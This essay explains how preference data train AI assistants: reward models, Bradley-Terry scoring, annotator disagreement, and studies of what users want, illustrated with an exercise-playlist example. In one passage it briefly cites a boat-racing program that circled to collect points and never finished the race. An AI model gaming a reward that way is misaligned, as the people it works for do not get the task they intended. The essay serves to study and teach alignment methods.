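# When the same request means different things: what preference data captures of users' intentions and values

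## How do people's choices between answers become a training signal?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that first learn to continue text from a huge body of writing and are then trained further to respond usefully to requests. Part of that further training uses preference data, which are records of people's choices between two or more answers to the same request. This approach is easy to understand when one answer is plainly better, but it gets harder when the better answer depends on who is asking.

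Two people each type "make me an exercise playlist", one wanting fast music for a run and the other slow music for stretching. Given the same two lists, one fast and one slow, they choose opposite lists, and neither is making a mistake. Their request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the right answer depends on. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives a programming example, "Write a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the features, and whether a beginner should be able to follow the code.

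### From a choice to a score

The best-documented early version of the training comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Before any comparing began, contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. With the playlist standing in for the real requests, the rest goes like this:

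1. A request comes in: "make me an exercise playlist".
2. The imitating model produces two candidate answers, say the fast list and the slow list.
3. An annotator, a person who compares answers for training, picks one. The record keeps the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.
4. A second model, the reward model, trains on many such records until it gives chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
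5. The assistant answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

OpenAI's team hired about 40 contractors and gathered comparisons on about 33,000 requests. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained with these comparisons to those of the original GPT-3, even though InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

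People are asked to compare answers, rather than give them marks out of ten or write more answers by hand, because they find it far easier to judge two answers than to write a better one, as Lambert points out in a 2026 lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. Comparisons also work where no answer is correct. In Lambert's example, most people can say which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish they like more.

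Step 4 needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so people should choose A in about 73 of every 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

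Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the choices and searching for scores that make them likely. For each record, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chooses A and 1.31 when the annotator chooses B, so each choice of B changes the scores more. These changes cancel out when annotators choose A 73 times in 100. Given enough choices on the same pair, the gap between the two scores therefore reflects the share of choices that each answer won.

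Step 5 trains the assistant to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, with a number β setting the weight of that penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in the ideal result, each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher than B. With β at 1, the ideal assistant gives A 73% of the time. With β at 0.25, it gives A about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but a moderate lead among annotators can still result in an assistant that gives the same answer almost every time.

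Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. An answer's score follows from how much more likely the trained assistant is to give it than the starting model was, so they put those probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score. The method makes the same assumption about choices and uses the same record of a request and two answers.

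### The score has no place for the person

The reward model's score is written r(x, y), where x is the request and y is the answer, with no input for the person asking. The runner and the stretcher typed the same words, so the fast list's score is the same for both people, and so is the slow list's. If a user adds "for my run", the score can reflect that, because it is now part of the request. Anything that affects a choice but never reaches the reward model is called hidden context.

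The annotator and the user are also often different people. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the writer of each request wanted, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. They acknowledge that an annotator's guess could differ from what the user meant, and that annotators could not see where an answer would be used. An annotator who sees the playlist request doesn't know whether the playlist is for a run or a stretch. They may assume the more common case or imagine what they would want themselves, but the data includes only which answer they chose.

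Annotators on the project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is respectable for open-ended requests, and Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers on an earlier summarising project agreed with each other at the same rate. But to save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. For those pairs, the data cannot show whether a second person would have chosen differently, so the reward model has to pool across similar requests to estimate the share of people who would prefer each answer. The team says InstructGPT's behaviour fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its annotators and researchers, and does not claim to have captured human values in general. The annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, doing a paid job under written instructions.

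Lambert makes a related complaint about the single number, which has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and even the layout of the screen showing the comparison. Training then optimizes the model heavily for that number.

Four years after InstructGPT, developers draw on more than paid annotators, but they still use human comparisons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that a chat may enter training when a user presses a feedback button such as thumbs up or down. The summary also lists synthetic data, generated by other models, and does not state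 how much of the preference data came from people.

According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, but the judge varies. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side, so that at least the person who asked makes the choice. Developers need no judge for mathematics, where they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or for an instruction like "respond in all lowercase", which a few lines of code can check. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes developers using preferences generated by language models alongside those of humans. These methods help little with the playlist, because it has no answer key and a person or model has to judge it. A model given only the request and the two lists has no more information about the run than an annotator did.

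Anthropic also says it aims this later training at the values in a written constitution for Claude. That moves part of the decision from annotators to whoever drafts the document. It also raises the question of what the choices were meant to measure.

### Instruction, intent, preference, interest, value

People describe this kind of training as aligning an assistant with "human intentions", "human preferences" or "human values". These terms mean different things, but people often use them without saying whether they differ. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several possible targets for alignment and finds problems with nearly all of them.

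An instruction is only the words of a request, so an assistant could follow the runner's instruction by giving her twenty songs with "exercise" in the title. Gabriel illustrates such literal compliance with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a program in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

Intent is what a person wants from a particular request, including what they leave unsaid. The runner wants music fast enough to run to. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instruction and intent, but expects it to be hard because the unsaid part may depend on a whole culture's understanding of what words imply. He also thinks it would be a mistake to consider only intent, because people sometimes form intentions based on bad information, and some people intend harm.

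A preference is a ranking of one option over another, expressed through a choice or rating. Gabriel discusses revealed preferences, which people show through their behaviour. These are useful because a system can observe them, but the same behaviour can fit many different goals. Someone might choose the fast list because they plan to run, because they like techno, or because it happened to be longer. Revealed preferences also raise ethical problems, since people prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and often come to want less when they have had little. Gabriel considers using informed preferences instead, the ones a person would have if they were rational and knew the facts. That would remove many errors, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

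A person's interest is whatever is good for them, whether or not they choose it. If the runner's knee is only half healed, a slower list that holds her pace down might serve her interest but frustrate her intent. Gabriel finds a fair amount of agreement about what makes a life go well, such as health, security and friendship, which counts in favour of interests as a target. But he objects that something can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to it, as when someone would benefit from theft.

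Values are the hardest to define. Gabriel describes them roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, but grants that in practice an AI system could only follow people's beliefs about such facts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls this too vague to use and proposes that values are the criteria people use to choose, excluding those that are only means to something else. The second definition is more workable because we can ask people what their criteria were. Here, then, a value means something a person considers worth pursuing or respecting and would give as a reason for a choice. For example, the runner would be acting on a value if they refused songs whose lyrics demean women, however good the beat.

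Training on people's choices assumes that those choices reflect users' intentions and values. Ouyang and colleagues say they aimed at the user's inferred intention, but they collected annotators' preferences. A preference matches the user's intention only if the annotator guesses that intention correctly and chooses accordingly. Inferring values from preferences requires a further assumption, which Li observes most alignment work makes by treating preferences as concrete expressions of values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists ways this assumption can fail: preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances.

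### Four reasons to want different answers

Two people who use the same words may want different answers because they mean different things by them. A third user who types "make me an exercise playlist" might be using "playlist" loosely to mean a sequence of exercises, such as squats and then push-ups, in which case music of any speed would be the wrong answer.

The runner and the stretcher are better described as having different circumstances. They agree on what the words mean, but they want different lists because they are about to do different things. If the stretcher went for a run tomorrow, she would probably want the fast list too.

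Differences of taste remain after that swap. Two people on neighbouring treadmills at the same speed may want different music, one techno and the other country. Knowing more about the exercise wouldn't settle the difference, and neither would normally call the other's choice wrong.

People also differ in their values. Two runners may enjoy the same song, but one leaves it off the list because of how the singer treated people. Unlike the country fan, she has a reason she would give others, and she may well think they should leave the song out too.

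The four kinds of difference can overlap. Someone who only ever stretches may have come to use "exercise" to mean stretching, so that a difference in circumstances has become a difference in how she reads the word. A liking for local musicians could be a taste or a value, depending on whether the person would defend it. The distinction still matters for what an assistant should do, but preference data don't record it. All four differences leave the same record of a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, as does an annotator's accidental click. If two people differ in their circumstances, each has a right answer, and a medium-tempo compromise suits neither of them. If they differ in their values, the developer has to decide whether the assistant should go along with what each person wants, even if the assistant knows exactly what that is.

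## How often does the right answer depend on who is asking?

To measure directly how often the right answer depends on who is asking, researchers would need a group of people who had all typed the same request. Each person would say what they had wanted, then try an answer that suited someone else. If a person who wanted a playlist for running could happily use one made for stretching, the difference between the two people wouldn't matter much. The existing evidence is less direct. A team at a music service sorted real playlist requests by whether the answer should depend on the listener, another group counted how often paid annotators disagreed, and a survey asked 1,500 people how an AI should behave in general.

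### Playlist requests on a streaming service

The closest match to the playlist example comes from Zvuk, a streaming service whose users mostly type in Russian. In *Learning When to Personalize*, Buzaev, Sukharev and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,000 real playlist requests from its logs, with no more than two from any one user, into 19 categories. They treated nine categories as personal, meaning that a good playlist should depend on the listener, including moods, work and study, travel, romance, and sport (such as "for running"). The other ten cover requests they thought could mostly be answered from the words alone, such as "TikTok trends 2025" or songs in the style of the Beatles. The personal categories accounted for 42% of requests.

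That 42% rests on judgements about kinds of request, made without asking the people who typed them, and some of those judgements could have gone the other way. "For a party with my father-in-law" and "for a coffee shop" both count as non-personal, presumably because the music has to suit someone other than the listener. But the right playlist for the party still depends on whether the father-in-law likes jazz or heavy metal, which the request leaves out. The team wanted to know when a user's listening history should shape the playlist, which is a narrower question than whether the request leaves out something important. The share of requests that leave out something important could well be higher than 42%. The figure also covers only music, where taste probably matters more than it does in a request to fix a spreadsheet formula.

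The team then built the distinction into the way the system ranks songs. Each track t gets two scores between 0 and 1. The score s_llm(x, t) reflects how closely the track matches the words of the request x. To calculate it, a language model converts the request and a description of the track into two lists of numbers and compares them. The score s_cf(u, t) estimates how well the track suits user u, based on what that person has played, skipped and liked. The final score is:

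s(u, x, t) = s_llm(x, t) × s_cf(u, t)^α(x)

The exponent α(x) is also between 0 and 1. It comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that the request belongs to one of the personal categories. Any positive number raised to the power of 0 is 1, so the user's history drops out of the score when α is 0 and counts in full when α is 1. Unlike the reward model's r(x, y), this score can differ between users who make the same request.

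Suppose a famous running anthem matches "for running" at 0.9 but suits this user at only 0.4, while a techno track matches at 0.7 and suits her at 0.9. When α is 0, the anthem scores 0.9 and the techno track 0.7, so the anthem ranks higher. Raising α to 1 lowers the scores to 0.36 and 0.63, and the techno track ranks higher once α passes about 0.31. The best of the four classifiers the team tried agreed with the human labels on about 88% of held-out test requests, compared with about 58% for always guessing "non-personal".

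Twenty people typed their own requests and compared two playlists for each, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. One version never used listening history, one always used it at a fixed strength, and one adjusted the strength to the request. The participants made 254 judgments, 19 of them ties. In the other 235, they preferred the adjusting version 125 times, the fixed-strength version 73 times and the version without listening history 37 times.

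Buzaev and colleagues also give these results as 53.2%, 31.1% and 15.7%, which are shares of all wins, not win rates. Each comparison involved only two of the three versions, so if every pairing came up equally often, a version that never lost would have only about two thirds of the wins. On that assumption, the adjusting version won about 80% of its decided comparisons, the always-personal version about 47%, and the never-personal version about 24%. The paper doesn't give head-to-head counts, so readers can't check the assumption or see how often the adjusting version beat the always-personal one. The closest it comes is a set of Elo ratings, as used in chess, which rely on the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. The adjusting version leads the always-personal one by 67 points, which under the standard chess formula would mean winning about 60% of the time.

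The sample was only twenty people, who gave about 13 judgments each, so a few listeners with strong habits could have moved the totals, although the team reports that the differences were statistically significant. The test has an advantage over most annotation projects because the people who judged the playlists had requested them. It is reasonable evidence that listeners often prefer a playlist that reflects their history, and that using the history every time is worse than using it selectively.

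A listening history reveals more about a person's taste than their circumstances. "Make me a playlist for running" specifies the activity, so the main unknown is taste, such as whether the runner likes techno or country. "Make me an exercise playlist" leaves the activity open as well. Years of listening data would be enough only for someone who always does the same exercise or always exercises to the same music.

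### When annotators disagree

Preference data for AI assistants cover a much wider range of requests, but the person judging usually isn't the person who asked. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose requests come mainly from real conversations with chatbots. They used the existing annotations and worked with the datasets' creators to release each annotator's answers, which had been public only in combined form. The original public version of HelpSteer2 had also left out the pairs with high disagreement.

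MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four annotators said which answer they preferred, if either, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference, and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

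How often annotators disagree depends a good deal on how strong a disagreement has to be to count. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone either called a tie or had only a slight preference. A stricter count includes only pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. That gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, so HelpSteer2 has less disagreement overall but more strong disagreement.

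To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed with one another. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
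|---|---|---|
| Which reading of an underspecified request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because the task was beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
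| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Underspecification here means that the two answers reflect different but valid readings of the request. For example, one user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer was a server's introduction of itself and its strengths, and the other was a command prompt ready for instructions. Such cases make up roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs (20% of 39%) and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs (22% of 24%). These estimates rest on small samples, and the three labellers agreed only moderately about causes.

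Several other rows involve differences between users. A physics student and someone who has just overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" need different explanations because their circumstances differ. People may disagree about two refried bean recipes in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" because their tastes differ, and about whether an assistant should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet because their values differ. Preferences about length could fall into any of these categories, since one person wants a short answer because she is in a hurry and another because he finds long ones tiresome. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preferences like these, and say that factors such as length, complexity and underspecification influence over 75% of disagreements.

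Even so, 39% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often users want different things, because annotators have to guess at the user's purpose. Two might picture a run and two a stretch, even if everyone who typed the playlist request was a runner. If all four picture a run, the fast list wins unanimously and the request looks clear in the data, even though stretchers type the same words. If both candidate lists are fast, no choice between them could reveal that stretchers exist.

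Some disagreement between annotators has little to do with the user. A confusing rating screen, for example, could split annotators over a request that every user means in the same way. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of annotator disagreement into three kinds: the data, which may be ambiguous or of poor quality; the task, including its wording and interface; and the annotators, including their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes. These can combine, as when people from different groups read the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

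The choice of annotators can hide differences too. MultiPref used 189 annotators and HelpSteer2 roughly 1,000. Both required fluent English, and HelpSteer2 recruited only in the United States. Users worldwide would probably disagree about some things these groups took for granted.

### What reward models and automated judges do with the split cases

The disagreements would do less harm if a reward model gave similar scores to two answers that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset, starting from the small language model Llama 3 8B, and measuring the gap between the two answers' scores on 500 pairs held back from training. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, 1.34 when they diverged sharply, and 0.86 when most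 called a tie. The split cases had a somewhat smaller gap than the agreed ones, but still a much larger gap than the ties.

The researchers also tested whether a developer could use a small gap to predict that people would disagree. Suppose a developer has one pair that sharply divides annotators and one that doesn't, and guesses that the pair with the smaller gap is the divisive one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Guesses based on gaps from the team's Bradley-Terry models were right between 44% and 49% of the time, and training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's made little difference. With two larger existing reward models, of 27 and 70 billion parameters, the guesses were right 49% and 40% of the time on MultiPref.

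A single score for each answer can't distinguish two playlists that everyone finds mediocre from two that each delight half of the listeners and annoy the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their reward model predict a spread as well as an average for each answer. The averages would be similar within each pair, but the divisive playlists would have larger spreads.

Training this model requires turning averages and spreads into predictions of annotators' choices. The method assumes that the difference between the two answers' scores follows a bell curve across annotators. Differences of less than 0.5 in either direction count as ties, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators giving that response, and training brings these predictions closer to the real shares.

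On the same test of spotting divisive pairs, this approach was right about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It predicted which answer people preferred about as well as the ordinary reward models did. Another version, which predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 scores, reached 65% on HelpSteer2 but was slightly worse at predicting the preferred answer. Both methods did better than chance, but a developer using either would still miss many divisive pairs.

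Developers also use language models as automated judges to compare assistants, and these judges often pick a winner even when human annotators disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested could declare a tie, but on MultiPref it picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators diverged, compared with 73% of pairs where they agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57% of diverging pairs and 65% of agreed pairs, but also in 65% of the pairs with the sharpest disagreements.

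An assistant can respond to an underspecified request by asking what the user meant or by covering several possible meanings. For the exercise playlist, it could ask "Is this for running or stretching?" or provide one list for each. In the study, a language model scored both kinds of response to a set of underspecified requests. Responses that covered several meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions.

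They also examined WildBench, a test of assistants that uses real users' requests and an automated judge. Their reward model picked out the 50 requests most likely to divide people, and eight of these were underspecified. An assistant asked for clarification in six of the eight, and its response lost in five of those six. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the average scores don't prove that the judge was wrong, since two playlists may well be more useful than a question. But a developer who used these scores to choose between assistants would favour the ones that don't ask, without having checked what users prefer. The team compared answers from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, and newer judges may score them differently.

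### The same word can mean different things

Another approach is to ask people what they want from an AI in their own words. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, includes a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, with samples chosen to be representative of the United States and the United Kingdom. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the answers to one open question, in which respondents imagined giving an AI a set of core principles and described the traits it should consistently show and the behaviour they didn't want. The answers averaged about 40 words.

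One researcher read every answer and recorded which values it mentioned, using a list adapted from psychological research. The most common was truthfulness, which 729 people (49%) asked for. Friendliness and care, usefulness, politeness, and protection from harm came next, each appearing in 21% to 23% of answers.

Most people who asked for truth just used a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into detail wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to gather information from all sides so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or wanted the AI to reject political correctness when it got in the way. Many wanted it to admit when it was unsure. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, also separates these ideas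 when grouping people's preferences, with one group for being honest and not lying, another for factually true statements, and another for consistent answers that disclose uncertainty.

These demands are often compatible, since an expert consensus can come with sources and a note about what remains uncertain, but they can also conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a participant who asked an AI about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. Someone who defined truth as expert consensus could have wanted those same replies. The analysis shows that people have competing ideas of truth, but it doesn't show how common each one is because most of the 729 people didn't explain what they meant.

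People who ask for truth may not choose it, either. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of them contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors, perhaps without noticing them.

Respondents clearly disagreed on other subjects. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should behave like a human. Of those, 57% were in favour, 33% were against, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some wanted a warm companion, while one called the idea "very creepy". Restrictions on what an AI may say came up in 11% of answers, with 65% of those in favour and 23% against. Some people described such restrictions as preventing harm, and others described them as censorship.

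Respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another made a similar exception for abusive language. A single choice between two answers can't capture a rule like this, since someone who picks the formal answer might still want an informal one when they ask for it. However, the survey question encouraged such responses by asking people how the AI should adapt to different contexts, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people drew the distinction.

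The percentages should be read with some caution. A second researcher independently labelled a tenth of the answers, and the two researchers agreed only moderately. The main researcher had also seen a language model's labels for the same answers before finishing her own. People answering briefly tend to mention whatever is on their minds, so the 51% who didn't ask for truth may have taken it for granted. They were also giving instructions for an AI in general, rather than for a particular request.

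Other parts of PRISM involve particular requests. After the survey, participants had up to seven conversations with AI models, including some about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. As in the Zvuk test, people judged answers to their own requests. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these ratings to see how much it helps to know who someone is.

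A fairly simple model that ignored the participant's identity and history correctly predicted which of two answers the participant would rate more highly 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information was the participant's written feedback on other conversations, such as a request for shorter answers, but it improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. The priorities people had stated in the survey made no detectable difference, and adding demographics and experience with AI made the predictions slightly worse. Switching to a better model that still used no information about the person added 1.11 points.

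Chen and colleagues also found lasting differences between participants, especially over length. On the scale they used, a standard increase in length raised ratings by 0.23 on average, but this effect varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.17. The same increase therefore raised ratings by only 0.06 for someone one standard deviation below the average, and by 0.40 for someone one standard deviation above. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to tell reliably which of them cared about length.

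The same person's ratings also varied from one conversation to another. For most of the features Chen and colleagues measured, this variation was at least as large as the lasting differences between people. Some of it must come from changes of subject, because participants wrote their own opening messages. For the same reason, the data can't show what two people would have wanted from identical words. Still, the variation is consistent with the example of the runner who wants slow music on the day she stretches, since knowing who she is would not be enough to choose her playlist.

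## What does one choice between two answers show about the person who made it?

Suppose the runner from the playlist example compares the two lists herself and picks the fast one. Her choice shows only that she picked that list over the other on that occasion. To predict what she would like next time, a developer would also need to know why she picked it, how much she cared, what her choice depended on, and whether she wanted either list at all.

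### Reason, strength and condition

The two lists probably differ in more than tempo. Suppose the fast list also has thirty songs to the slow list's twelve, and opens with a friendly sentence. Her choice counts equally in favour of all three features. She would turn down a slow list of forty songs if she had chosen for tempo, but might take it if she had chosen for length. A reward model can only separate these reasons by using other comparisons, which won't help much if the fast lists in the data are usually long.

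Two people can also make the same choice for different reasons. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) describes this in a related task, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another and sometimes give the same label despite understanding the sentences differently. Two runners might both choose a fast playlist over a slow one, one for the beat and the other because the slow one includes a singer she refuses to support. Their difference would show only if they were offered a fast playlist that included that singer.

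The record also leaves out how strong the preference is. One runner may barely care which list she gets, while another can't run to slow music. In the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger preference is one the person would repeat more reliably. A score gap of 3 means choosing the fast list 95% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 means choosing it 55% of the time. But the person with the larger gap is only about 1.7 times as likely to choose the fast list on a single occasion (0.95 divided by 0.55), so one choice is weak evidence of how strong the preference is.

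Some researchers ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people, participants could call one answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or call the two "about the same". Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better", but in only 58.6% of the "slightly better" ones. The group was very small, and some of the changes may have been ties instead of reversals. Still, the researchers considered the slight preferences unreliable enough to test their models only on the strong ones. A dataset that records only the preferred answer gives strong and slight preferences equal weight.

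Developers sometimes collect more information about annotators' judgments than they use in training. OpenAI's annotators rated each InstructGPT answer from 1 to 7 and recorded specific faults, such as failing to follow the instruction. But the formula Ouyang and colleagues give for training the reward model uses only which of two answers the annotator ranked higher.

The runner's choice also holds only when she is about to run. The record of a single choice doesn't include that condition, or exceptions like those that PRISM's respondents wrote into their rules.

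Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested how people's comparisons of answers change when they know more about the user. For example, an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that praises its antioxidants could mislead someone with high blood pressure. The researchers collected 1,881 requests that three language models all classified as needing more context. The models then generated follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as whether the user has high blood pressure. For a sample of these requests, some human evaluators compared two assistants' answers after seeing only the request, while others also saw the invented details about the user.

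Evaluators agreed somewhat more when they saw the details. Depending on which pair of assistants they compared, 66% to 71% of judgments matched the majority view without the details, and 71% to 75% did with them. These figures are low, because each example had three evaluators and two matching judgments out of three already count as 67%. When the assistants' answers were unchanged, none of the increases among human evaluators was statistically significant. Evaluators who saw the details were also about 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choices by surface qualities such as style, tone and length. Perhaps people rely on how an answer looks when they don't know what the user needs.

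Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can change which assistant wins. Without it, human evaluators favoured Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash over OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the assistants and the evaluators had the details, the assistants wrote new answers and GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. When only the evaluators had the details, they judged the original answers and Gemini stayed ahead by 51% to 41%. Automated judges given those same original answers favoured Gemini by 53% to 39% without the details and GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with them. The study is therefore only modest evidence that missing context changes people's choices. The effect should be larger for the exercise playlist, where a single detail determines which answer is better. Evaluators in the study had to weigh a list of details, and two competent general answers might meet those about equally well.

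### The answer that nobody offered

A user who wants music for stretching asks for an exercise playlist and gets two fast lists, one techno and one rock. She picks the rock list because she finds it slightly less jarring. A reward model trained on her choice will give fast rock a higher score for exercise, although she wanted neither list. Asking why she chose it or how strongly she preferred it might reveal the problem.

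How often this happens depends on how varied the candidate answers are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the range of answers people choose with the range that language models produce. The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample from each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four answers to each. The researchers had selected two of the answers to reflect opposing values and a third to balance them. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3.

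Most of the requests tested one of two differences in values that political scientists had identified in a long-running international survey. The first is between traditional values, such as religious belief, and secular, rational ones. The second is between concern with economic and physical security ("survival") and concern with individual autonomy ("self-expression"). For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that doesn't mention religion. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0, and each person's score was the average.

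In every country, the scores clustered around the middle but spread widely in all directions. The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and an automated judge scored their answers the same way. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some leaned towards traditional and survival values.

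Some of the spread among people must be due to chance. If the two dimensions were equally common, each participant would have seen only about seven requests on each, so even people with identical values would have ended up with different averages. But chance doesn't explain why the models were all on the same side of the middle. Malaviya and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which an automated judge rated GPT-4o's default answers as better suited to Western and better-off users. That evidence is weaker, because human ratings matched the judge's only weakly to moderately.

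Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, in effect asking the same question several times. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this, only 15% of the sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help. Asking one model to write all four answers together, and to make them represent diverse values, raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

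They also tested whether the candidates affect what an assistant can learn. An automated judge stood in for an annotator with fixed values, for example by always choosing the more traditional answer, and they trained models on its choices. With independently generated candidates, even from 21 different models, training barely moved the assistants towards the chosen values. With the varied candidates, the trained models beat the original models in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge made the choices in every version, so the improvement came from the difference in candidates.

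The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening request of each conversation, annotators chose among four answers, of which three were written together to be different and one was an ordinary answer from Llama.

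Varied candidate answers help only if they differ in the same way that users' wants do. A model asked for exercise playlists that "represent diverse values" might offer protest songs, hymns and independent artists, all at a tempo suited to running. The developer would think to include slow music for stretching only if they knew, or guessed, that people use the word "exercise" for different activities.

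### When someone else makes the choice

So far the runner and the stretcher have made their own choices, but in much preference data a hired annotator chooses for them and has to guess what they meant.

OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT told annotators to favour answers that followed the user's intention, even if the user had worded the question badly. Annotators shouldn't assume that "football" meant American football, and they could reward an answer that asked for clarification if the request was too confusing. An answer generally shouldn't assume details from outside the request. In borderline cases, the instructions for the final evaluations told annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves, which replaces the user's intention with the annotator's preference.

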